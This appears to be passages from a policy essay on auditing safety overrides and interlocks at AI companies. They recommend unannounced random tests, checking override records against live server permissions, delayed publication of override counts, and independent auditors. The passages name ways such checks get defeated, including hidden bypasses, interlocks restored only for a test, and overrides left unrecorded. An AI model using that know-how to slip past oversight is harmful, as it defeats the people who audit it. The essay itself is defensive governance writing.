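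The tests should be unannounced, so that nobody can restore a bypassed interlock just for the test, and should cover jobs chosen at random. If a hidden bypass affects 5 per cent of jobs, 20 random tests have a 64 per cent chance of finding it, and 60 tests have a 95 per cent chance. The tests should include an expired override as well as an expired lease. FMJ's engineers recommend making a named person or role responsible for testing emergency stops and other rarely used safeguards on schedule. They also recommend comparing the records with the actual wiring. For an AI company, this means comparing the list of overrides with the permissions its servers are using.

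Publishing the counts would let outsiders notice a trend that staff have got used to. Ebersman and colleagues estimate that a provider needs a negative trust anchor about once a quarter or less, so a provider that reported ten in a quarter would need to explain why. They cite a public notice by Comcast, an American provider, about a failure at faa.gov in 2013 as an example of disclosure. An AI company might publish an override only after it had ended, because a live list would show attackers which jobs had less protection.

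The company shouldn't reward managers for low override counts, because the easiest way to lower the count is to stop recording overrides. An outside auditor should choose and run some of the live tests, and the company should publish those results beside its own override counts. If a company reports few overrides but fails the auditor's tests, it probably has unreported bypasses or a broken interlock.
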